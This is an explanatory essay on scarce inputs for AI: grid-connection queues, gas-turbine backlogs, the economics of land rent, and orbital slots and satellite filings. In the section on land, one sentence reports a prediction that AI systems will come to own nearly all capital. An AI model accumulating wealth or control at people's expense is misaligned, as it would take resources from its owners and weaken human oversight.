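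The research company BNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Data centres that already have power can keep running while newcomers wait, but the pause also applies to established companies that want to expand.

### PJM and the federal rules

In PJM, local utilities handle many of the requests from data centres, so there is no single queue comparable to ERCOT's. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, had about 47 gigawatts at some stage of contracting in September 2025. In 2024 it warned developers of the largest projects that they might wait up to seven years for a connection. AES Ohio, a much smaller utility, expects 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, nearly triple its current peak.

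The region is short of power plants as well as lines. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for 30 of those. Its auction for generation in 2027/28 fell 6.6 gigawatts short, according to Mondaq's *FERC issues anticipated order on data center co-location in PJM region*.

In summer 2026 PJM proposed a rule that would have put later data centres at a lasting disadvantage. According to POWER Magazine, the plan would have cut power to certain large customers during shortages, at first only those that began service after 1 June 2027. Newcomers could have avoided the cuts by bringing matching new generation, a condition that data centres already in service would not have had to meet. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects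 most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

FERC had already started a wider reform. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked it to standardise the rules for connecting facilities of 20 megawatts or more. The department wanted study deposits to be standard and each new customer to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades it causes, as White & Case explain. In June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders don't themselves change any rules.

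The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other proposals concern flexible demand, customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs. A one-year review would help a late owner, but it wouldn't shorten the time it takes to build a power line.

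These reforms apply mainly to future customers. FERC doesn't intend to disrupt agreements that data centres have already signed, and it wants grid operators to allow time to finish those that are nearly complete. This is reasonable, since few companies would invest billions in a data centre if a regulator could later give its connection away. But the result is similar to replacing first-come, first-served allocation with an auction after most of the sites have gone. Whoever signed under the old rules keeps the capacity, even if someone else would now pay much more for it.

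### Britain and Ireland

Other countries have the same problem. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found that requests to take power from the high-voltage grid rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025. About 140 data-centre projects made up 50 gigawatts of the June total, more than the whole country's recent peak demand. Some projects, not all of them data centres, had connection dates in the late 2030s.

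Britain has gone further than the United States in reordering its queue for connecting power plants to the grid. In December 2025 the grid operator gave priority to about 283 gigawatts of generation and storage, out of more than 700, based on whether projects were ready and needed under the government's energy plan. Applicants who had waited for years lost their places. An early position in a queue is much less secure than a signed and working connection, because a government willing to upset people can take it away.

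In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. The Irish regulator adopted rules in December 2025 that require a new data centre to have generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its demand. A late entrant can therefore get a connection, but it has to pay for generation or storage that many of its established competitors never needed.

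### Local moratoria

A local government can block a data centre that has land and power. The board of Loudoun County, at the heart of the Virginia cluster, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The city of St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of US projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025.

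Pauses like these usually protect existing data centres from new competitors nearby. They also make communities that still accept data centres more valuable, and Leicht expects those communities to ask for more in return. A first mover that has already built there avoids those higher demands, though a county can still raise its taxes.

Political support for data centres can change quickly. In 2025 Governor Abbott was courting AI companies and had called Texas the epicentre of AI development. A year later, with an election approaching and voters angry about data centres and power lines, he halted approvals. Two other leading Texas Republicans asked regulators to reject $33 billion of new high-voltage lines. Rejecting them would keep existing connections scarce for longer.

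### The second queue, for gas turbines

A developer that can't get power from the grid may try to generate its own, usually with natural gas, but it then has to join another queue, for turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and each can build only a limited number a year.

Buyers of gas turbines can pay a deposit to reserve a place on the production line before they place a firm order. GE Vernova told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. It planned to reach an annual output of 20 gigawatts in 2026 and 24 gigawatts by 2028. Building 80 gigawatts of turbines would take four years at the 2026 rate.

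After delivery, a large plant takes a year or more to install and test. It also needs a gas pipeline and emissions permits. A company that joined the queue at the end of 2025 could easily wait until 2030 or later for power from a new plant, about as long as for many grid connections.

As with chips bought in advance, early buyers pay for their slots, so an owner who has money but orders late mainly loses time. High prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, but they have been cautious since a boom in orders collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories.

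New suppliers have also appeared. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, announced the sale of 29 turbines to the data-centre developer Crusoe. The turbines are based on Boom's engine design and can together produce about 1.2 gigawatts. Smaller turbines usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but a buyer that would otherwise wait until 2030 may accept the extra fuel use.

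### Existing power plants and long leases

The fastest way to get a grid connection may be to make a deal with someone who already has one. In 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data-centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner wanted to supply more of its power directly to the campus, but FERC rejected the necessary agreement that November. The two companies then agreed to send the power over the grid instead, under a contract that lets Amazon take up to 1,920 megawatts until 2042.

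Other companies have made similar deals. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner is restarting. In December 2025 Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centres, for $4.75 billion plus its debt. Restarting a reactor adds to the power supply, but buying power from a plant that is already running mostly takes it from other customers.

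Existing plants are valuable partly for their grid rights. PJM (2026) notes that FERC has allowed the owner of a retiring PJM plant to transfer the plant's right to feed power into the grid to a replacement plant. An old coal plant that loses money can therefore still be worth buying for its connection. PJM also has a fast track for up to ten new generation projects a year, but Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* reports that each must provide at least 250 megawatts, which leaves out smaller owners.

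Buying a power plant doesn't let the new owner use it however they like. CES's *PJM responds to FERC's December order on co-located load* explains that before a PJM plant can supply a data centre beside it, the owner must go through studies, give up a corresponding part of the plant's grid rights and sign a new agreement. The developer pays for any upgrades.

Companies can hold sites for even longer through data-centre leases, which run for up to 30 years. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total includes such leases, along with equipment, energy and some unrelated items.

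Chips need replacing every five years or so, but a power connection doesn't. An owner with a 30-year lease can fill the same building with six successive generations of chips, each of which gets more computing out of the same electricity than the last.

### Ways round the queue

**On-site generation.** In 2024 the AI company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis about four months after work began, and mobile gas turbines supplied much of its early power. Enverus counts 23 Texas projects, totalling about 12 gigawatts, that have bypassed the grid-connection queue by generating their own electricity. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside the state's connection process.

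On-site power is more expensive than grid power but often worth it. Suppose grid power costs $60 a megawatt-hour and on-site power costs $100. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so on-site power costs it about $350 million a year more. If its chips cost $35 billion and last five years, leaving them idle for a year wastes $7 billion, 20 times the extra cost of on-site power.

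On-site power has other drawbacks. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case one breaks down, and neighbours may object to the noise and pollution. In Memphis, opponents challenged xAI for running turbines without permits.

**Flexible demand.** Grids use their full capacity for only a few hours a year, such as on hot summer evenings. A data centre that agrees to use less power at those times can sometimes connect before the utility has finished its upgrades. ERCOT offers early connection to customers that let it reduce their power automatically when local lines are overloaded. SPP has a similar service that lasts up to seven years, by which time it expects customers to have arranged a permanent supply.

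Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual use. That equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, though in practice they would make smaller cuts over more hours. The researchers checked whether there was enough generation but didn't model bottlenecks on particular lines, so the figure is probably too high for places with crowded grids, such as northern Virginia.

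Flexible electricity use suits some kinds of AI work better than others. A company can pause a training run and resume it later, but customers expect a chatbot to answer even when electricity demand peaks on a hot evening. An owner with data centres in several regions can move work between them, which a small owner with one site can't do.

**Building abroad.** A developer can also build in a country with spare power. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Leicht doubts that this will solve the problem for long, because opposition to data centres may spread to allied countries, while sites in autocracies are vulnerable to export controls and regional unrest. Leicht also argues that a country that completes one or two big projects becomes the obvious place for the next, which gives early hosts an advantage over later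 ones. Some companies hope to avoid the search for land by putting data centres in orbit.

### How long an early position lasts

A rich late owner can use these alternatives to get power sooner at a higher price. It can rent smaller turbines, accept interruptions, buy a company that already has grid connections or build in another country, and may have power in two or three years instead of seven. A smaller owner has fewer of these options. It may be unable to post $50 million of security or reserve a turbine years ahead, and will probably have to rent computing from someone who can.

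As with chips, a head start in connections fades only if total capacity keeps growing. Suppose the first mover has five gigawatts of connections, an equally rich late owner has none, and they split all new capacity equally. The late owner has a third of the total once 10 gigawatts have been added, and 45% once 50 gigawatts have been added.

If local bans and cancelled power lines stop growth after the first 10 gigawatts, the late owner stays at a third of the power, however good its AI is at finding sites. Its AI could design a more efficient data centre, but the first mover could copy the design and use it with twice as much power. A first mover that already has the connections it needs may therefore have little reason to oppose a moratorium.

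## Land and the income of those who own it

Land is the standard example of a rival asset in fixed supply. Utilities can add grid connections, given enough time, but engineers have reclaimed only a tiny fraction of the world's land from the sea. Economists have argued for two centuries about who should get the income from land. If AI and robots make labour and machines abundant, land may be one of the few productive things that stay scarce, and its owners could collect a large part of everyone's income.

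### Ricardo's theory of rent

The classic theory of rent comes from Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo defined rent as what a farmer pays for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". Payment for barns or fences doesn't count, because it is a return on invested capital.

Suppose that, with the same labour and equipment, the best of three plots yields 100 quarters of grain (an old measure), the middle one 90 and the worst 80. While good land is plentiful, nobody pays rent. Once the population needs grain from the middle plot as well, a farmer would pay up to 10 quarters to use the best plot instead.

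| Plots in use | Rent on best plot | Rent on middle plot | Rent on worst plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 0 | – | – |
| Best and middle | 10 | 0 | – |
| All three | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The owner of the best plot goes from earning nothing to 20 quarters a year without doing anything. Mill remarked in *On Rent* (1848) that landowners are the only large class paid for owning something nobody produced.

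Better technology can lower rents. Suppose people need 270 quarters, the output of all three plots, and a new method raises every yield by half. The two best plots now produce 285 quarters, so nobody needs the third. The best plot earns 150 − 135 = 15 quarters, and total rent falls from 30 to 15. But if demand for grain also rises by half, all three plots come back into use and total rent rises to 45. The effect of AI on rents similarly depends on whether it reduces existing demand for land by more than it adds new demand.

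### Henry George's tax

Henry George expected progress to favour landowners. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* describes how he arrived in San Francisco in 1858, failed as a gold prospector and became a typesetter and journalist. In an 1868 essay, he predicted that the coming railroad would enrich people who already owned land and businesses, and make life harder for those with only their labour to sell.

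George's book *Progress and Poverty* proposed replacing all other taxes with a single tax on the value of land, excluding buildings and other improvements. According to Owens in *The Henry George Portfolio*, the book outsold every other book in English except the Bible in the 1880s and 1890s. The economic argument for the tax is strong because it can't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on buildings discourages construction. Landlords also can't easily pass the tax on to tenants, who already pay as much as the location is worth to them.

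Astral Codex Ten's *Does Georgism Work?* gives the example of a plot that costs $10,000 and leases for $500 a year. A tax that takes the whole $500 would push the plot's price towards zero. A tax of half the rent would leave the owner $250 a year, and a buyer who wants the same 5% return would pay only $5,000. The loss falls on whoever owns the plot when the government announces the tax, because later buyers pay the tax but get the land for less.

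### Land's share when everything else is abundant

The share of a rich economy's income that goes to landowners would depend mainly on how readily people replace land with other inputs, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the rent of land rises by 10% relative to the price of other inputs, people use about 5% less land relative to those inputs when σ is 0.5, and about 20% less when σ is 2.

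Let T be the amount of land, N the amount of all other inputs, and *a* a constant that sets the importance of land. A production function with constant elasticity of substitution gives output as

Y = [a × T^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In a competitive market, each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. It follows that

land's income / other income = (a / (1 − a)) × (N / T)^((1−σ)/σ)

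Suppose land starts with 5% of income, and AI and robots then increase all other inputs 100-fold.

1. At the start, the ratio of land's income to other income is 5/95, or 0.0526.
2. The amount of land doesn't change, so the growth in other inputs multiplies this ratio by 100^((1−σ)/σ).
3. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1. The ratio rises 100-fold to 5.26, and land's share becomes 5.26/6.26, or 84%.
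4. When σ is 1, the exponent is 0, and land keeps its 5%.
5. When σ is 2, the exponent is −0.5. The ratio falls to a tenth of its old value, and land's share becomes about 0.5%.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same rule to AI and workers, so more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity between the two is above 1 and raises it if it is below 1.

| Elasticity σ | Land's final share | Growth in output | Growth in total rent |
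|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 17-fold | 282-fold |
| 1 | 5% | 79-fold | 79-fold |
| 1.25 | 2% | 86-fold | 35-fold |
| 2 | 0.5% | 91-fold | 10-fold |

Landowners get richer in every row, even where their share collapses. When σ is 0.5, land also limits output to 20 times its original level, however many robots people build, and each unit of the other inputs ends up earning about 3% of what it did before. A worker who competes with the robots would suffer the same fall in pay.

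### Estimates of the elasticity

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs are above 1 for buildings. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2023) cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (which includes Pittsburgh) that found 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial property. Another study found about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin. At these values, 100-fold growth in other inputs would cut land's share from 5% to between 1.4% and 2.7%.

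These figures measure how well steel and labour replace land in producing floor space. They are much weaker evidence about growing food or collecting sunlight, where adding a storey doesn't help. Hirano and Toda also argue that an elasticity below 1 would eventually push interest rates towards infinity, which nobody has observed. This is weak evidence about an economy full of robots, because in their model land is the only asset people can save in.

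The past three centuries suggest that people have found good substitutes for land. Farmland rents made up about a fifth of England's national income in the mid-eighteenth century and make up well under 1% today. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes land as the main constraint on the economy before the Industrial Revolution, as labour is now. Coal then replaced firewood, which had needed huge areas of woodland, and fertiliser later raised crop yields.

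City land has done better than farmland. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income comes from housing and from companies' markups. The value of housing includes the land under it. If land started with 10% of income instead of 5%, its share after 100-fold growth would be 92% when the elasticity σ is 0.5 and 1.1% when it is 2, so the elasticity matters much more than the starting share.

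### What economists expect from advanced AI

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, study machines that can fully replace workers. If people can also build more of everything else that production needs, the economy can keep growing just by adding machines, and wages needn't fall. If production needs something fixed, such as land, that input eventually limits growth. Real wages then fall, and the owners of the fixed input receive all the rents. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers could suffer even if factories needed no land, because rich people would outbid them for homes near city centres.

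Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, although labour's share of income still falls towards zero and most income goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before advanced AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. Restrepo concedes that this argument fails if production needs other finite resources, since the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. But AI may help expand the supply of land and energy, and the combined income from labour and land would still rise.

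A tenant who owns no land will take no comfort from that last point. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that scarce inputs such as rare-earth minerals may limit growth in any case. For Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to replace the use of materials, space and energy as well as labour.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect inequality to come mainly from machines and companies for a long time. They put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, far below its level in the distant past, and see few signs of a recovery. This figure excludes most of the value of urban land, which comes from being near other people.

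Company shares are also unevenly distributed, with the richest 1% of American households owning 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half owning 1%. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this will protect them. The price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a typical house's value comes from the building and the neighbourhood rather than the land itself. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy. Korinek and Stiglitz's model of city centres suggests instead that the best neighbourhoods will matter more. Much depends on whether people who no longer commute still want to live in the same places.

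In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies to Trammell and Patel that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100%. For labour's share to vanish while workers still earn something, the return on new machines would have to stay high enough to attract savings forever, however many machines there were. Any need for land would tend to lower that return. Trammell and Patel partly agree. They expect natural resources to take all income eventually, once people have filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, so their dispute with Albrecht about land is mostly about timing.

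Today's landowners may also not be the ones who benefit. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a foreign owner of AI uses its income to buy a country's entire capital stock, though the paper says this is largely because the foreigner has nothing else to buy in the model. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper predicted, in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, that AIs themselves will end up owning nearly all capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs will know more about them than people do. This worry seems less serious for land, which is easy to identify and value. An obedient AI would also share what it knew with its owner.

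### What a late owner pays for land

A late owner can buy land at any time, but the price already includes the growth that buyers expect. If rents grow at a steady rate *g* and investors want a return *r*, the price of a plot is

price = yearly rent / (r − g)

A plot that leases for $500 a year costs $10,000 if buyers require a 5% return and expect no growth in rents. If everyone learns that AI will make rents grow by 3% a year, the price jumps to $500/0.02, or $25,000. The existing owner gains $15,000, while someone who buys at the new price earns 2% a year in rent and 3% in price growth, for the same 5% return as before.

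Suppose the first mover has $1 million in land and the late owner has $1 million in other assets that don't change in value. After the news, the land is worth $2.5 million, and the late owner's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 29%. Buying land now won't restore that share, because the late owner has to pay the new price.

The late owner would have kept its share if, before the news, it had held the same proportion of its wealth in land as the first mover. This is easy for an investor who can buy a little of everything, harder for a company whose wealth is tied up in its own business, and impossible for someone who starts with nothing.

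Land prices can also rise faster than rents. In Hirano and Toda's model, young workers put a fixed fraction of their wages into land, so land prices follow wages. With an elasticity of 1.25 and 100-fold growth in other inputs, their formulas imply that land prices rise 88-fold and rents 35-fold. An early landowner could then keep up with the rest of the economy even as land's share of income fell. But savers may prefer company shares to land, and if AI replaces workers, few young people may have wages to save.

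### Taxing or taking the land

A majority that did not gain from rising land prices can still tax the increase. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such a tax could compensate workers without discouraging production, so everybody could gain from the new machines. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that taxes on unimproved land and similar assets raise only limited revenue today. They expect these taxes to become more valuable as labour income, which funds most of modern government, shrinks.

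Trammell and Patel point out that a land tax can't collect more than land earns, so it would do little about inequality while natural resources earn only 5% of income. This seriously limits the tax as a general remedy, but it matters much less to someone worried specifically about landowners. If σ were 0.5, land would earn 84% of income, and the government could in principle collect nearly all of that. If σ were 2, there would be little to collect, but landowners would also receive only a small share of income.

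To tax land alone, assessors would have to separate its value from that of improvements such as irrigation. The tax would fall equally on someone who had just bought land at full price and a family that had owned it for centuries. Landowners who received most of a country's income would have plenty of money to fight the tax.

Governments have sometimes gone further and taken the land. Between 1947 and 1950, during the American occupation, Japan's government bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords and resold most of it to the tenants who worked it. Inflation had made the compensation nearly worthless. Land is easier to confiscate than software or money because nobody can hide it or take it abroad.

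### Building upward and using empty land

Owners can get more use out of the land they have. A ten-storey building provides ten times the floor space of a single-storey one with the same footprint, though each extra floor usually costs more to build than the one below. Cheap robot labour would make tall buildings more affordable. In many cities, planning laws limit height to well below what engineers could build, so a government could increase the supply of floor space by raising those limits.

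Land also makes up very little of the cost of building AI data centers. If a one-gigawatt campus occupied 1,000 acres of Montana pasture at $920 an acre, the land would account for less than $1 million of the project's roughly $50 billion cost. Even at 100 times that price, land would be only about 0.2% of the total. In Ricardo's terms, pasture like this is close to the worst land in use and earns almost no rent.

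Solar power could eventually change this. A solar farm in a sunny place produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, which solar farms could supply from 350,000 square kilometres, or 0.2% of the world's land. If electricity use grew tenfold, they would need about 2%. At a hundred times today's use, they would need 23%, an area larger than Africa, and would compete with farms, forests and cities for land. Replacing one site with another is easy while most land is empty and hard once it is full, so a single elasticity can't describe both situations. Before land fills up, owners might turn to nuclear power, more efficient chips or sunlight collected in space.

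## Orbits and radio frequencies

A company that can't find a site with enough power may look to space, where it would need neither land nor a grid connection. But useful orbits are rival too, because satellites need room to avoid collisions, and two that transmit on the same frequency can interfere with each other. Governments have allocated most of the rights to orbits and frequencies by a priority rule, much as utilities allocate grid connections, and some of the resulting disputes go back half a century.

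### One ring and many low orbits

A satellite about 35,800 km above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to hang still and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Only one ring around the Earth, the geostationary orbit, allows this. The ring is about 265,000 km long, so interference limits the number of satellites more than physical room does. A one-metre dish tuned to 12 GHz receives signals from a patch of sky roughly two degrees wide. If two satellites in that patch transmit to the same region on the same frequency, the dish picks up both.

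Spacing satellites two degrees apart gives 180 slots, the total used in van Fossen's *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (1999). This count is rough because satellites can sit much closer together if they use different frequencies or serve different regions, and more than 500 now work in the geostationary ring. But a slot with a view of Asia's cities is worth far more than one over empty ocean.

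Low orbits, below about 2,000 km, come in many altitudes and directions. A satellite there crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service requires a constellation. Low orbit, like a road, becomes rival only as it fills. Satellites on crossing paths can collide at 10 km a second or more, scattering fragments that endanger other spacecraft nearby. Air drag clears debris from below 500 km within a few years, but fragments at 1,000 km can stay up for centuries.

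### How a country files for an orbit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the international register of satellite frequencies and the orbits that go with them. Only sovereign states can file, as both sides accepted in a Tongan court case published by PacLII, so a company has to find a government to file for it. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the procedure for most commercial networks:

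1. **Filing.** The government sends the ITU a coordination request with the planned orbit, frequencies and coverage. The ITU has four months to check the request against its rules, list the networks it might affect and publish it.
2. **Coordination.** Other governments have four months to comment. The applicant then has to negotiate with those whose networks it might disturb, for example by agreeing to lower its power or avoid certain frequencies.
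3. **Notification.** The government sends in the final technical details, and the ITU enters them in the register if they pass its checks.
4. **Bringing into use.** The operator puts a working satellite in the right orbit and keeps it there for at least 90 days.

The whole process may take up to seven years. Some networks in low orbit don't need coordination. According to ITU's *Non-geostationary-satellite networks (Non-GSO)*, these begin with an advance notice instead, but the seven-year limit still applies.

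Coordination works on the principle of "first come - first served" (Henri 2014). Suppose country A files for a position in January and country B files for the one beside it in June. B has to protect A's network from interference, even if B's satellite is ready and A hasn't started building. A has to negotiate, but B will usually make most of the changes. If they can't agree, B can show that it tried and ask the ITU to register its network anyway. B must then stop any harmful interference it causes. If A hasn't brought its network into use after seven years, its claim lapses.

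In some frequency bands, called planned bands, the ITU reserves an orbital position and frequencies for every country to serve its own territory, whether or not it has a satellite. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, follows separate procedures for these bands, which include satellite television. In the race for 100 sites, this would be like giving each owner some sites before the race began. The reserved positions protect latecomers very well, but many have stayed empty for decades because a satellite serving one small country rarely pays for itself.

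### The Bogotá Declaration

In December 1976 eight countries on the equator, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá to challenge first-come, first-served access to the geostationary orbit. Their *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (JAXA, 1976) claims sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above their territory. Keeping a satellite there would require permission from the country below, and satellites already in place would confer no rights. The parts above the open sea would belong to all humanity.

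*The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* points out that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate outer space. The eight countries replied that the geostationary ring exists only because of the Earth's gravity and so isn't part of outer space. This argument was weak because every orbit around the Earth depends on its gravity.

The equatorial countries' complaint about fairness was much stronger. They said that rich countries had carried out a "technological partition of the orbit" while claiming that nobody could own it. A country without rockets in 1976 had the same legal right to a slot as the United States, but little chance of using that right before the good slots were taken. But the proposed remedy would have helped only countries on the equator. A poor country elsewhere would have had to ask Colombia or Kenya for permission instead of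 negotiating with the United States.

Few other governments took the claim seriously, according to Oberst (2002) in *Regulatory Review*. In a 2015 joint statement published by the ITU, seventeen countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, again refused to recognise it. But the wider demand for fair access had some success. ITU conferences in 1985 and 1988 produced a plan that reserved a position for every country in some additional bands. By 2002 Colombia was asking for "equitable access" rather than sovereignty.

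### Tonga's slots

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, made money from the rule that the equatorial countries had opposed. An American satellite planner, Mats Nilson, noticed that any country could file for orbital slots for free, without showing that it could pay for a satellite. In March 1990 Tonga filed for sixteen slots between the Middle East and Hawaii, almost 9% of van Fossen's total. Tongasat, a company that Nilson owned with a Tongan princess and two others, would rent them out for about $2 million a year each.

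Intelsat, an organisation of more than 100 governments that ran much of the world's satellite traffic, objected that Tonga was hoarding slots for profit. In 1991 Tonga gave up ten of them in return for keeping six. It soon added three more, becoming the world's sixth-largest holder. An American company, Rimsat, leased some of Tonga's slots and filled them with cheap Russian satellites, starting in 1993.

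Tonga found its slots hard to defend. In 1992 an Indonesian company moved an old satellite into one of them. The two countries agreed to share the slot, disagreed about how long the agreement lasted, and eventually adjusted their satellites so that both could work there. In 1994 a Chinese satellite arrived one degree from another Tongan slot that was already in use. After Tonga and Japan protested, the satellite's owners moved it to a third Tongan slot and began to pay fees. The ITU could record who had priority but could not remove a satellite.

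Tonga also had to fill the slots to keep them. In 2002 or early 2003, Tongasat bought an ageing satellite and moved it to 70 degrees east. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) said doubters could call the satellite a mere placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away.

The largest known payment came from China, which placed a satellite in a Tongan slot in 2006 and later paid Tonga $49.9 million, according to RNZ (2018). About 93% of the money went to Tongasat. The princess by then owned 80% of the company. Tonga's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Tongasat had received the money unlawfully, according to Matangi Tonga's *Tongasat not entitled to receive multi-million Chinese grant-aid for Tonga, court decides* (2018).

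Tonga shows that a small owner can beat much richer ones under a priority rule if it claims early. But it earned a scarcity rent by filing forms, and contributed no satellites or rockets. This weakens one defence of priority rules, that they reward whoever makes a new resource useful. Beraja and Yuchtman (2026), in *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, find that the hope of such rewards has often driven innovation. Early American radio stations, for example, took frequencies by using them, and in 1926 a court supported one station's claim based on priority. The Radio Act of 1927 then gave the government power to allocate frequencies. Existing stations kept valuable rights for free, while newcomers were largely shut out.

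In *A Lost Connection*, Roberts proposes auctioning geostationary positions. An auction would have stopped Tonga from getting sixteen positions for free, and Tonga could not have afforded most of them.

### Satellites that exist only on paper

Tonga was one of many countries that filed for more than they could use. Filing was free until 1999, and countries without satellites feared that nothing would be left for them, according to *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space*. The ITU then introduced fees, but by 2017 these were still at most tens of thousands of euros, far less than a satellite costs.

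The problem became much larger in low orbit, where one filing can cover thousands of satellites. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000. In an article in *Science*, Andrew Falle and colleagues counted filings made between 2017 and 2022 for over a million satellites. Until 2019 an operator could secure the rights for a whole constellation by launching a single satellite.

An ITU conference changed this in November 2019 by adding milestones that begin when the usual seven years end. ITU (2019) describes them as applying to specific bands and services. According to Glaude (2020), an owner must have 10% of the constellation in orbit within two more years, 50% within five and all of it within seven. An owner who misses a milestone keeps a smaller claim. For example, someone who files for 100,000 satellites and has only 4,000 in orbit after nine years can keep a claim to 40,000, ten times the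 number in orbit. After 14 years, the claim shrinks to the number in orbit.

These rules remove empty claims slowly. An owner can hold priority for 100,000 satellites with only one in orbit until the ninth year. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would double almost 20 times at its recent rate.

### The largest constellations in 2026

SpaceX had more than 9,000 working Starlink internet satellites at the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of all working satellites, and it plans to have 42,000. In January 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) raised its approval for second-generation Starlinks from 7,500 to 15,000 (FCC, 2026). The FCC put off a decision on the other 15,000 or so that SpaceX wanted because the design was still largely unproven in orbit and the commission was worried about safety, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*.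 SpaceX has since asked for 100,000 third-generation satellites, according to Fierce Network's *SpaceX files FCC request for 100,000 Starlink satellites*.

Chinese organisations filed with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites in December 2025. Two constellations of nearly 97,000 satellites each make up most of these, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit*. To complete both within 14 years, China would have to launch an average of about 14,000 satellites a year. At the end of 2025, its two main internet constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, had fewer than 300 in orbit between them. The filings cost very little and keep China's options open, so they are poor evidence of what it will build.

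| Constellation | Satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink, second generation | About 30,000 | FCC has approved 15,000 |
| Starlink, third generation | 100,000 | SpaceX applied to the FCC in 2026 |
| Two largest Chinese filings | Nearly 97,000 each | Filed with the ITU in December 2025 |
| Amazon Leo | About 3,200 | FCC approved in 2020 |
| SpaceX's Starmind | 1,000,000 | FCC approved in November 2026 |

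A large company can also choose which government files on its behalf. In October 2023, SpaceX filed for 29,988 satellites through Tonga (de Selding, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*).

### Data centres in orbit

Starmind would be a constellation of data-centre satellites, each carrying AI chips powered by solar panels and exchanging data with other satellites by laser. Each satellite would be about 70–75 metres in size (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*), as long as a large airliner.

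The best place for orbital data centres is a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so gets almost constant sunlight. Leicht estimates that a solar panel there would produce four times as much energy as it would on the ground, and that 250 launches could deliver the equivalent of a one-gigawatt data centre. The start-up Starcloud has already run an Nvidia chip in orbit and plans 88,000 satellites. Google is also working on the idea.

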